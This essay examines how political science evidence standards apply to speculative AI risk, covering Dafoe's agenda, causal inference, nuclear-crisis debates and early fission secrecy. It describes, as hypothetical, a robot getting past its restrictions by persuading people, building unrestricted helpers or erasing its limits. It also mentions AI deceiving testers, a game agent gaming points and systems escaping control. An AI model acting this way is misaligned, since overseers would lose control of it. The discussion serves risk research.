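# Political science standards of evidence and the study of future AI risk

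## How did political scientists come to study AI risk, and what troubled them about it?

AI risk research is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm and what might prevent it. Some of that harm has already happened and left records. When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, for example, investigators can examine the logs. The largest harms that worry researchers have not happened. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and there are no past cases of either to study. Research on it is speculative, a term used here without criticism to mean reasoning about unprecedented events from argument rather than observed cases.

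Political scientists took up AI risk in the late 2010s. They study how governments, voters and armies behave, and their discipline rewards experiments, datasets and well-documented cases. AI risk seemed to matter a great deal, but there was very little they could study with their usual methods.

### From superintelligence to competition

Until about 2016, most people who wrote about extreme risks from AI were philosophers and computer scientists. Their main subject was superintelligence, a machine vastly better than people at all important tasks. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, wrote the best-known account of the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2022) recalled in *AI Governance*, an Oxford handbook chapter, that AI safety scholars at first prioritized thought experiments about superintelligence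 and later added empirical research on existing systems.

A thought experiment of this sort usually involves few actors. Someone builds a very capable machine and gives it a goal slightly different from the one they intended. The machine pursues the goal it was given, and the reader works out why stopping it would be hard. Competition was also discussed, and Bostrom's book has a chapter on worlds with several powerful actors, but the main subject was the relation between one machine and its makers.

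The field was also tiny. In a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe repeated a story from an early AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, where a doctoral student ran into their supervisor and each learned that the other had been quietly interested in the topic. By the time of a meeting in Asilomar, California, two years later, AI safety had research agendas and teams at top laboratories. Several people at that meeting said the politics of AI was now where AI safety had been at the Puerto Rico conference.

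Zwetsloot and Dafoe's short article *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) made clearer what political scientists could add. It observed that analysts sorted the dangers into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its builders did not intend. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to one culpable person or one faulty machine. Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe proposed looking further back, at structural risk, meaning harm that arises from incentives and competition among actors, with no single accident or malicious user to blame. Their test is whether the danger would fall much if one person behaved differently. If it would not, the cause lies in the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where they suggest it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so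 steep than what set the snow moving.

AI can change the situation that states are in, and an existing situation can change how people build AI. As an example of the first, if better sensors and image analysis let one country track another's missile submarines, the second country may fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. An example of the second is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly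 thinking of cutting the unit.

The Uber case is good evidence because investigators could establish who turned off what, and why, but it covers only one firm and one crash. The article's larger example is much weaker. On a prominent reading of the First World War, European railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to turn defensive fears into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still argue about how much the railways mattered. If scholars cannot settle a structural cause after a century of study and with the archives open, they will hardly find it easier to establish a structural cause of some future AI disaster.

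The category's boundary is also vague. Many accidents, including Uber's, have some structural cause, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post, acknowledges that the boundary remains vague even if the term is reserved for cases where such causes are especially important. But the idea did change who seemed qualified to speak about AI risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked for social scientists and historians, who study how wars and segregation come about without anyone necessarily intending them. With some exceptions, mainly in economics, those scholars had been slow to pay attention.

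### Dafoe's path from war to AI

Dafoe had wanted to study AI since his undergraduate years, when he read the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and saw its chart of computing power rising steeply into the future. He thought Kurzweil's comparison of computers with animal brains was "hugely problematic" but found the trend compelling. He began a doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell, where, he told 80,000 Hours in a second interview in 2025, the department regarded large claims about technology driving history as a straw man. He argued against that view in his master's thesis. One of his cases was Japan, whose rulers gave up firearms for about two hundred years, until the arrival of American steamships in 1853 made that choice unsustainable. He concluded that technology merely opens the door, and that military and economic competition "forces us through".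 The later idea of structural risk resembles this argument.

He then moved to political science and became "distracted", as he put it, by war between great powers. At Yale he studied the liberal peace, the finding that liberal democracies seldom fight one another, and reputation and honour as motives for war. According to the Oxford Martin School's biographical page *Allan Dafoe*, he also developed statistical tools for more transparent and credible causal inference and taught the capstone statistics course for doctoral students in political science. His methods won him the Leamer-Rosenthal Prize for Open Social Science, according to a speaker's biography from AI Summit London. He later told colleagues that their preferred methods, which he had helped to teach and make more rigorous, would not work for the questions about AI.

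For years Dafoe had reassured friends that there was still time, because machines could not beat people at the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, a program that could. Dafoe had planned to take up AI after getting tenure, but he wrote to Bostrom instead of waiting. GovAI, the research group he directed, says it was founded at Yale that year. It became a centre at Oxford in 2018 and left the university in 2021, the year Dafoe went to DeepMind. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy provided early funding. Its two gifts to Yale, which totalled $299,320 according to Good Ventures, paid for two research assistants and part of Dafoe's work in Oxford.

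In August 2018 he published a plan for the field. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, divided the work into three clusters and explained them by analogy with building a city. The technical landscape covers what the materials allow: which capabilities AI may acquire, when, and how costly it is to make them safe. AI politics covers the people who want different things from the city, here firms, governments, publics and researchers, and the damage they may do one another. Ideal governance asks what they would build if they could cooperate. The whole agenda concerns transformative AI, usually understood as AI that changes wealth, power or society as much as the industrial revolution did, or more; Dafoe deliberately set the bar a little lower, so as not to overlook small beginnings. He named four sources of catastrophe:

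- dictatorship that surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons make very hard to overthrow;
- war between great powers, by design or by accident;
- superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values;
- slow erosion of whatever people value, as each competitor gives up a little more of it to keep pace.

The agenda contains many questions, which Dafoe himself calls a "firehose", but only a fairly brief discussion of how to answer them. For AI politics, it lists mathematical and informal theory, case studies of the present and the past, close contact with the people involved, statistics, and scenario planning. For the technical landscape, it adds economic modelling, forecasting, and the pooling of expert opinion, but it doesn't list experiments for either topic.

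### Lost keys and lamplight

In an interview that Wiblin and Harris published on 18 May 2018, Dafoe said that almost all the political scientists he had spoken with thought the project important and worth pursuing, but had difficulty with its method. He said it is hard to quantify the future or run experiments on it, and scholars who are properly humble about it must keep so many possibilities open that they can draw few firm conclusions. He argued that in this field "the question should guide the research and not the method".

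The image comes from an old joke about a man who drops his keys in the dark but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. For Dafoe, the lamp is the set of methods a discipline trusts, and the keys are the answer it needs. A political scientist might study how voters react to a news story about AI because a survey experiment can measure that cleanly, when the danger may lie in a rivalry between two governments that no one can experiment on. Dafoe used the same image in 2025 about the Cornell sociologists, who in his view had dismissed large patterns in history because their close-up methods could not detect them.

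The image is good but incomplete. The man in the joke will know his keys when he touches them, but a researcher studying events that have not happened has no comparable way to confirm an answer, and may accept a wrong one. Dafoe seems to have felt this difficulty himself. In his agenda, three months after the interview, he told researchers to favour questions that are important and neglected but also tractable, and he counted a question as more tractable if it reduces to "resolvable questions of fact". This partly returns to choosing questions because they can be answered. He also advised students to present AI as an instance of a problem their discipline already recognised, such as the control of dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. He thought supervisors would be sympathetic if the framing was right.

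His "almost all" is limited evidence about the profession, because it is one man's impression of his own conversations and academics tend to be encouraging when a colleague describes a new project. It does suggest that the disagreement was less about whether AI mattered than about what a careful person may say on thin evidence. Dafoe illustrated this in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a set of slides from 2019, with an episode from 1939. The physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about ten per cent and thought the conservative course was to play it down, to avoid making a false claim. Leo Szilard accepted the same estimate but thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions, so that the government would not be unprepared. The example favors Szilard because the chain reaction worked, and false alarms are seldom chosen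 as examples. But his reasoning did not depend on being right about the physics. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, an earlier talk, Dafoe warned against three mistakes that fit the case: overconfidence that a thing will happen, overconfidence that it will not, and giving up on studying it because nobody knows.

### What the methods are

An election can illustrate the methods in dispute. Suppose a party sends volunteers to knock on doors, and the people they visit vote at a higher rate than everyone else. The visits may have raised turnout, or the volunteers may have chosen streets full of people who would have voted anyway. *Causal identification* means showing that a study's design and stated assumptions let researchers use the data to estimate the effect of a cause, here the visit, and not just a correlation. If the party chooses the houses by lot, the two groups differ only by chance before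 the visits, so a reliable difference in turnout can be attributed to the visits. That would be a *design-based study*, one whose causal claim rests on an experiment or on variation in the cause that is as good as random. It would still leave open the finding's *external validity*, the extent to which it holds outside the setting studied. Visits may get more people to vote in a low-turnout council election but have no effect in a presidential one.

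Other questions about politics can't be studied with a lottery. To learn why a particular coalition government fell, a researcher can do a *case study*, which is a close examination of one or a few historical episodes to find out how an outcome came about. The researcher reads the minutes, interviews the ministers and works out who walked out first and over what issue. To estimate whether the next government will lose its majority, researchers can use *expert elicitation*, which is a set procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements, usually as probabilities. For example, twenty election analysts each write down a probability, read one another's reasons and revise their estimates, and then an organiser averages the results.

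A *formal model* is a mathematical description of actors, choices and payoffs from which a researcher can deduce conclusions. In one such model, two parties care only about winning, and voters spread along a line from left to right each choose the nearer party. A party that stands anywhere except at the middle voter's position loses to a rival that stands there, so both end up in the middle. The deduction needs no data, and it cannot show by itself whether real parties are like that. A *scenario* is a detailed, internally consistent account of how events might unfold, offered without claiming that they will. For example, civil servants might write out, day by day, the week after an election that no party wins, and discover that two offices each expect the other to call the first meeting.

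### Three questions about AI

**Will rivals cut safety in a race?** In a technology race, states or firms hurry to reach a capability before their rivals, whether or not it is a weapon. Dafoe traced the danger to the rewards for being ahead. When these are large, even a competitor who would prefer that everyone slow down has reason to give up some caution for speed. How bad this gets depends partly on what safety costs, which Dafoe's agenda puts anywhere from one per cent to more than 100 per cent of the cost of developing a system. It also depends on timing. Dafoe reports one view that the safety problem would be manageable with two years to work on the finished system and almost impossible without them. He thought it plausible that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is smaller, but he asked whether that conclusion is robust and cited a model in which competition is most intense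 when the racers are far apart.

**Would an international agreement hold?** The agenda conjectures that states are more likely to cooperate when both see a strong interest in it and trust each other, when they agree on what counts as compliance and can check it quickly, and when cheating would bring little benefit to the cheater and little harm to the other side. Dafoe rated AI poorly on all the conditions about compliance and cheating. The precedent he discussed most was the 1946 American plan to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The plan failed, and in the interview he largely blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union, but he added that the episode "wasn't a clean, natural experiment" on whether binding control can work. One failure cannot show whether the idea was unworkable or the circumstances were unfavorable. AI also differs from the precedent because inspectors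 could identify the steps in nuclear production that people take only to make a bomb. AI is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy like electricity, and a system built for a harmless task can often do a harmful one.

There are no past cases from which to estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that no one has watched machine intelligence emerge before, and that there are no other civilisations from which to take a frequency. His research agenda relies instead on a survey in which the median AI researcher gave roughly a ten per cent chance that AI would outdo all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about twenty-five per cent within two. He cautions that these researchers are experts in building AI and have no known record as forecasters. Their estimates also concern when such AI will arrive, which is a different question from how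 likely it is to cause disaster. If someone did put the chance of disaster at one in ten and it never came, that would not show that the figure was too high.

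## What does political science demand of a causal claim, and why do AI risk questions fall outside it?

A claim that a canvasser's visit made somebody vote compares what that person did after the visit with what the same person would have done without it. Statisticians call these the person's potential outcomes. Let Yᵢ(1) stand for what person i does after a visit and Yᵢ(0) for what i does without one, with 1 for voting and 0 for staying at home. The effect of the visit on person i is

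Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

A visit that turns an abstainer into a voter has an effect of 1. A visit to someone who would have voted anyway has an effect of 0, and a visit that annoys a voter into staying at home has an effect of −1. A researcher can observe only one of a person's two possible outcomes, because each person either gets a visit or doesn't. Better records would not help, since the missing outcome never happened.

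Researchers therefore compare groups. They can subtract turnout among the people who got no visit from turnout among those who did, and the result always breaks down like this:

observed difference = average effect on those who got a visit + difference that would have existed with no visits at all

Suppose 60 per cent of the people canvassers visit go on to vote, against 45 per cent of everyone else. If the canvassers chose streets where 55 per cent would have voted anyway, the visits account for five of the fifteen points and the choice of streets for the other ten. Researchers cannot observe that 55 per cent, because the people on those streets were visited. If a lottery decides who gets a visit, turnout among the people not visited can be used to estimate how many of the others would have voted without one.

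When researchers cannot assign a treatment at random, they look for situations that resemble random assignment. A candidate who wins by forty votes probably resembles one who loses by forty, so researchers can compare what happens afterwards in the two districts. If one state changes a law and its neighbour does not, they can compare how outcomes change in each, assuming that both states would otherwise have moved in parallel. Keele (2015), in *The Statistics of Causal Inference*, stresses that a statistical estimate has a causal meaning only under assumptions of this kind, and that statistics can also produce strong evidence of a cause where there is none. Most designs also need the easily forgotten assumption that treating one unit does not affect the others, so that, for example, a canvasser's visit to one house does not change how people vote next door.

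### How far the norm has spread

Economists began to insist on such designs in the early 1990s, and political scientists followed after some delay. Both disciplines call this change the credibility revolution. *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science* (Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues, 2026) measures it using the full text of 91,632 articles from 156 journals, published between 2003 and 2023. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, coded each article on nineteen features of its research design. The paper mainly contrasts design-based studies with what it calls model-based studies, where the causal claim depends on the statistical model being right. A typical model-based study runs a regression that adjusts for the other variables the researcher happened to measure, then treats the remaining association as an effect.

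Research assistants checked the language model's coding by hand-coding two samples of about 200 articles. The two codings matched 98 per cent of the time on whether an article was quantitative, but only 73 per cent of the time on its research design. For design-based studies, the figure was 84 per cent. The broad trend is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

Among quantitative articles that try to explain something, the design-based share rose from 15 per cent in 2003 to 40 per cent in 2023, while the model-based share fell from 57 to 39 per cent. Survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen respondents different pieces of text and compare their answers, made up 44 per cent of the design-based work in 2023. If survey experiments are excluded, the design-based share that year falls to 27 per cent.

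International relations is the subfield closest to most AI risk questions, and the figures for it are mixed:

| Subfield in 2023 | Quantitative share of all articles | Design-based share of explanatory quantitative articles |
|---|---|---|
| American politics | 84% | 52% |
| Comparative politics | 57% | 38% |
| International relations | 27% | 43% |

Quantitative scholars of international relations have adopted the new designs about as readily as anyone else, but most scholars in the subfield do not do quantitative work. Design-based studies made up at most 12 per cent of the subfield's articles that year, calculated by multiplying the share of articles that were quantitative by the share of those that were design-based.

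Design-based research also carries prestige. Within eleven years, design-based articles from 2011 had gathered on average about fifteen more citations than model-based articles from the same year. Torreblanca and colleagues do not attribute this gap to the method, since topic and quality may differ too. Design-based studies make up 57 per cent of the explanatory quantitative articles in the *American Political Science Review*, the discipline's flagship journal, compared with under 20 per cent in *European Union Politics*. They make up about half of such articles by authors at the top universities, compared with about 28 per cent at universities ranked around fortieth. Dafoe taught at Yale, which is near the top of most rankings, so the colleagues who worried about his methods probably held a stricter standard than the average political scientist.

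Torreblanca and colleagues classed only 240 of the study's 91,632 articles as quantitative work whose main aim was to predict. This matters a good deal for AI risk, because political scientists explain past events and have little practice in publishing statements about the future.

### Dissent inside the discipline

Counting designs may understate the revolution's influence. In *Measuring the Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, Pepinsky calls himself a partisan of the movement and says that one of its lessons is when not to make causal claims. He gives the example of his own article on Malaysia's 2013 election, which showed that a district's ethnic make-up and its area each predicted the governing coalition's vote. He made no causal claim because he had no design that could support one, and he says he would never have written the article that way without his training. A count of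 designs would miss the revolution's influence on this article.

The objection is fair, but few authors seem to have followed his example. The share of openly descriptive quantitative articles hardly changed in twenty years, and Torreblanca and colleagues found that model-based studies have made causal claims at a steady rate since at least 2010. If many authors had stopped making such claims, at least one of those figures should have shifted.

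Other critics reject the standard itself. *Theory before method* (2026), an article in the *International Political Science Review*, argues that the shift towards causal identification rests on a flawed premise and increasingly marginalises qualitative and observational research. This marginalisation is not obvious in the overall numbers, since 59 per cent of the articles in the big count were qualitative, normative or formal, but it is more plausible in the leading journals. In 2013, the international relations theorists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt argued that simplistic hypothesis testing was bad for their field. The historian Gavin cited them in *What We Do, and Why it Matters* (2014), where he wrote that the emphasis on method had made research questions narrower and less interesting to anyone outside the profession.

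Critics also point out that these designs are hard to apply to large, one-off processes such as democratisation or state formation, however important those processes are. The arrival of transformative AI would be another such process. This difficulty does not show that the norm has steered researchers away from the topic, because a method can be unsuited to a topic without anyone having discouraged its study.

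### When nobody has had the treatment

Now put countries in the place of voters. Let Y be 1 if a country suffers an AI disaster within some period and 0 if it does not, and let the treatment be exposure to systems capable enough to cause one. The risk that countries would run if all of them were exposed is

(share exposed × disaster rate among them) + (share not exposed × disaster rate they would have had).

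Researchers can count everything in the first bracket. The last rate in the second bracket is a missing potential outcome and could be anything from 0 to 1. If 40 per cent of countries had lived with such systems and a tenth of those had suffered a disaster, the first bracket would equal 0.04. The risk would then lie between 0.04 and 0.64, which is a wide range but does rule out some answers.

No country has yet lived with the systems in question, so the share exposed is zero and the first bracket disappears. Without further assumptions, the data are consistent with any probability of disaster from 0 to 1.

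The canvassing data are also weak without the lottery. Suppose half the people were visited, and turnout was 60 per cent among them and 45 per cent among the rest. With no assumption about who got the visits, the average effect could be anything from −42.5 to +57.5 percentage points, a range as wide as the one for AI. The lottery narrows the range because it lets researchers use each group's turnout to estimate what the other group would have done in its place. A researcher studying AI disaster has no exposed group from which to make such an estimate, so a cleverer design cannot help.

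The largest harms also make it hard to compare treated and untreated units. A system that escaped human control in one country would probably spread to others, which would violate the assumption that treating one unit does not affect the rest. With human extinction, the unit is the whole world, so there is no other unit to compare it with.

People who estimate AI risk make further assumptions. They may assume that a system that deceives its testers about small things would also deceive them about large ones, or that governments would race for AI as they once raced for battleships. Such assumptions can narrow the range a great deal, and historical case studies are one way to argue for them. But the estimate is then only as good as the assumptions, because it doesn't rest on random assignment.

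### What 81 quiet years can show

Even a long record without disaster narrows the range less than one might expect. The United States used two nuclear weapons within a week in August 1945, and nobody has used one in war in the 81 years since. Gavin (2020) observes in *How Dangerous?* that this held while eight more states built the bomb and nuclear-armed states went through repeated crises and some wars.

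Suppose every year carries the same chance p of nuclear use, and that what happens in one year has no bearing on the next. The chance of 81 quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)^81. Statisticians usually discard any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)^81 = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036,

or about 3.6 per cent a year. That may sound reassuring, but over a century it compounds to a little more than 97 per cent. The record therefore fits a world in which nuclear use within a hundred years is nearly certain. It fits a world with no risk at all just as well. To bring the upper bound for a century down to 10 per cent, the quiet would have to last about 2,800 years.

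The calculation also depends on choices that the record does not determine. October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, was surely more dangerous than most months since, so the chance has not been constant. Starting the count just after the bombings is also a choice; if 1945 is included as a year of use, the annual bound rises to about 5.7 per cent. A single figure, unlike a bound, would depend on what someone believed about the annual rate beforehand. If they began by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 81 years without use would give a chance of 1 in 83 for the next year and about 55 per cent for the next century.

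The AI systems that cause the most worry have no years on record. As the number of years in the formula approaches zero, the upper bound rises to 100 per cent, the same result as in the argument about countries.

### The dispute over nuclear blackmail

Since nuclear wars are too rare to count, some political scientists have counted crises instead. The January 2013 issue of *International Organization* included two such studies, which seemed to contradict each other.

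In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied more than 200 compellent threats going back to 1918. A compellent threat demands that a rival give something up or change course, while a deterrent threat demands only that it refrain from something. They found that states with nuclear weapons succeeded about as often as states without them. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) studied fifty-two pairs of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal won more often. He argued that a state with more warheads expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run a higher risk of one, and the other side backs down.

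Both findings could be true, since having nuclear weapons is different from having more of them than a nuclear-armed opponent, but the argument was mostly about data. In a blog post, Kroenig (2013) called his rivals' results "nothing short of bizarre". Almost nothing in their dataset predicted whether a threat would work, and some versions of the analysis in their online appendix suggested that weaker states did better. He concluded that the coding must be biased. It is reasonable to be suspicious of a new dataset that conflicts with everything older, but the dispute was over how much of an advantage strength confers.

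Correct data can also give odd results for a simpler reason: states choose their threats. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, gives an invented example in which strong states demand 90 per cent of what is at stake, weak states demand 30 per cent, and each group gets its way half the time. Their success rates are identical even though the strong states take three times as much. Someone who counted only successes would miss the difference, even with data on five hundred crises of each kind.

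Sechser and Fuhrmann did try to deal with this problem. According to Debs, a political scientist at Yale, they modeled which threats states make, assuming that the post-1945 period affects whether a state issues a threat but not whether the threat succeeds. That is hard to believe, because the years after 1945 also brought new alliances, the United Nations and the end of most empires, and any of these could affect how a target responds. Debs also criticized Kroenig's argument. Its conclusion follows if a larger arsenal makes a nuclear war less damaging to its owner, but the statistics do not test that premise, and anyone who thinks both sides would be destroyed regardless of arsenal size will reject it.

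Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that his result did not hold under other reasonable ways of coding the variables and specifying the model. They called it "extremely unrobust".

Gavin objected to both studies at a more basic level. He thought the statistical work could not explain, or even properly describe, the standoff over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962, which he considered the most dangerous nuclear crisis in history. He also thought it gained little from including confrontations over Haiti or El Salvador, where nuclear weapons may have played no part. He was more concerned with outliers among nuclear crises than with averages. He added that the most important crises for understanding deterrence may be missing from every dataset, because fear of nuclear weapons stopped anyone from starting them.

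Sechser and Fuhrmann (2014) replied that nobody can call a case exceptional without knowing what is typical. They also argued that statistical analysis can reveal effects that don't appear in archives, since leaders may never mention a nuclear danger that is obvious to everyone in the room, even though it may change how they behave. Both points are sound, but they are more helpful to someone who wants to know how an ordinary crisis will go than to someone who fears one very bad crisis, as most people who study AI risk do.

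The dispute continues thirteen years later. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps neglected how states select themselves into crises. When both sides can see a crisis coming and back out, those that stay in tend to be well matched, so the size of their arsenals doesn't predict the winner. Arsenals should matter when the threat comes as a surprise. They tested this against the few cases of nuclear compellence since 1945. A roundtable review, H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, reports one scholar's count of nineteen overt nuclear threats. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that studies have found no effect, a limited effect and a substantial effect of nuclear weapons on crises, depending on their methods and coding.

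Gavin observed that political scientists rarely asked why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945 and how to keep it that way, although this is what an official would most want to know. The outcome has been the same every year, and there is "little incentive" to study an outcome that never varies. AI catastrophe has never happened, so its outcome hasn't varied either, and researchers lack the kind of crises and open archives that nuclear scholars could debate.

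### Could AI extinction be invisible to science?

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) are pessimistic about whether theory can help where observation fails. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. They ask what a mathematical model would need to contain before we could learn anything from it about the usual argument for this hypothesis, but they do not assess whether the hypothesis is true.

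They explain the approach with a rocket. Alice aims her rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model that could test Bob's objection may be wrong about many things, but it has to let the Moon move. Applied to the argument for extinction, the same reasoning gives a list of requirements:

| Step in the argument | What a model must contain |
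|---|---|
| People cannot fully specify what they value | Human welfare as something complicated, and not an action with the label "help" or "harm" |
| Almost any goal gives a powerful agent reason to take things apart for resources | A world whose parts the agent can dismantle |
| Taken far enough, this kills everyone | An outcome that represents extinction |
| Restrictions on the agent eventually fail | At least one way round them |

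They illustrate the last step with a robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a helper that nobody told to stay inside, erase the chalk, or do something its makers had not thought of. To capture any of this, a model needs other agents, the possibility of copying, restrictions that exist inside the world and can therefore break, or facts that the designers did not know.

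Two more requirements apply to any model. Its makers must have tried to represent the real thing. Chess, for instance, is a poor model of a war between medieval kingdoms. For a rigorous proof, a team of excellent experts must also be able to work out nearly the best strategy for each goal and show that it is nearly the best. This is possible for some versions of poker but not for the real world. Each item in the table makes a model harder to solve, and none of the example worlds Kovarik and colleagues use to illustrate the items can be solved this way.

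The alternative to theory is experiment, but nobody should test directly whether AI would cause extinction, and gathering indirect evidence usually requires building more powerful AI, which increases any danger there is. So theory may be too hard and experiment too risky, and a real danger might be "invisible to current scientific methods".

The argument is careful, but it establishes less than the title suggests. The step from "each requirement adds complexity" to "no tractable model can meet them all" is a guess, as Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge. They also ask for rigorous proof, which is a high standard. Weather forecasters cannot solve the atmosphere's equations exactly, but they have learned a great deal by running approximations on computers. Kovarik and colleagues concede that a world too complicated for proofs could still serve as a test bed for experiments, and that researchers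 might split the question into parts and study each with a manageable model, as much ordinary science does. For example, people can already observe whether an agent finds loopholes in its instructions. In a boat-racing video game that the paper mentions, an AI system learned to go round in circles for points instead of finishing the race.

The claim about experiments has weakened too, since companies are building more powerful systems whether or not anyone studies the risk. A researcher who tests an existing system adds little to the danger. The harder problem is that these tests only show how weaker systems behave, and a system able to defeat every restriction could behave differently. Applying the results to such a system requires an assumption about how behaviour changes with capability, which the experiment does not supply.

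Splitting the question up creates its own problem, because steps that each hold in their own small model may not all hold together in one world. A government would want to know how powerful a system must be before the trouble starts and whether anyone will build one. Even a complete proof would not settle either question, because the hypothesis concerns goals pursued without limit.

The paper deals with a single agent that has the wrong goal. It predicts that structural risk, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, will be just as hard to demonstrate formally. It offers no analysis for this, but it seems likely, because a model of structural risk would have to include several governments and firms that respond to one another, as well as the machines.

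### The parts of AI politics that researchers can identify

Political scientists can study much of AI politics with standard methods, and public opinion is the easiest case. Researchers could tell a random half of a sample that a rival country is ahead in AI, then ask everyone whether safety tests should delay new systems. The difference between the halves would be a properly identified effect, but it would be the effect of reading a sentence on answers given a few minutes later. Torreblanca and colleagues point out that in survey experiments generally, the researcher varies information and leaves political conditions as they are.

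Nuclear scholars have already done this. In 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published survey experiments on Americans' willingness to use nuclear weapons. Although Gavin has doubts about method, he called the work "very interesting and innovative". He also described a failure of nuclear deterrence as an experiment everyone hopes nobody will run.

Researchers could also use laws and regulations to test causal claims. If one state required AI developers to report accidents and a similar neighbouring state did not, researchers could compare how reporting changed in the two. If a rule covered only systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing, they could compare developers just above the line with those just below it. That would work poorly if developers trained slightly smaller systems to avoid the rule, although evidence that they did so would also be useful.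 Researchers could also randomly assign some teams of programmers a rival and a deadline, then compare how many checks they skip with how many other teams skip.

Each of these studies is relevant to a large question about AI but doesn't answer it. The programmers' experiment would show that competition makes people careless when a few hundred dollars are at stake, but someone would still have to argue that heads of government behave the same way. A survey could show how much an inspection clause adds to public support for a treaty, but not whether two governments would keep to the treaty once one believed it was six months from a decisive lead, because no government has been in that position.

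## What have case studies of past technology races found?

In 1945 the United States had a decisive lead as the only country with the atomic bomb, and some of its officials seriously considered giving the bomb up. Their memos, letters and cables survive, so researchers looking for evidence about technology races have mostly studied the early nuclear age and the missile and space programmes that followed.

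Most of these researchers chose their cases with AI in mind. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), for example, summarised the development of the atomic bomb for its lessons, though he warned readers to treat it "not as a map" but as another traveller's account of a journey in a nearby land. He added that the process depended partly on chance and might not turn out the same way twice.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

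People who worry about AI sometimes cite Leo Szilard as someone who saw a dangerous technology coming years ahead and reduced the risk. Katja Grace examined that story in a 72-page study, using primary and secondary sources and two interviews. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, published the study. MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), lists her conclusions and states that nobody had separately vetted them. Weart's account of the events, *Scientists with a secret*, draws on physicists' papers and oral history interviews.

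Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, soon after fleeing the Nazis for England. He patented the idea in 1934. According to AI Impacts, a group that collects such cases, the British authorities had agreed by 1936 to keep the patent secret. A patent normally makes an invention public, and in 2014 Grace asked a historian of nuclear secrecy how this one was supposed to help (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). She concluded that Szilard may have wanted either secrecy or the military's attention, and that the patent got him neither.

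In 1935 Leo Szilard suggested that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his nuclear chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he was after money because he took out patents.

News of uranium fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. Enrico Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, that a cable might follow asking him to hold back results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and said he was studying fission, but didn't mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and published their finding that a uranium nucleus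 releases neutrons when it splits.

Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing by mid-March. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Fermi, who disliked secrecy but accepted a majority vote, asked the journal to hold the papers. When the French result appeared, Fermi thought there was nothing left to keep secret. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released. A chain reaction can sustain itself only if, on average, at least one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus.

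Szilard's friends put together an agreement very quickly. Victor Weisskopf cabled the terms to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but editors would delay printing, and cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists agreed, as did a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly all important American physics papers. Niels Bohr also went along, though he doubted that the plan would work.

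Joliot refused. His colleagues later recalled several reasons. They thought a bomb was many years off, believed in open science, and feared losing money for nuclear power if somebody else published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics department. The US government's account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes the refusal to the appearance of an American letter in the *Physical Review*, which had been sent in before all the Americans had joined. Publication continued freely for about another year.

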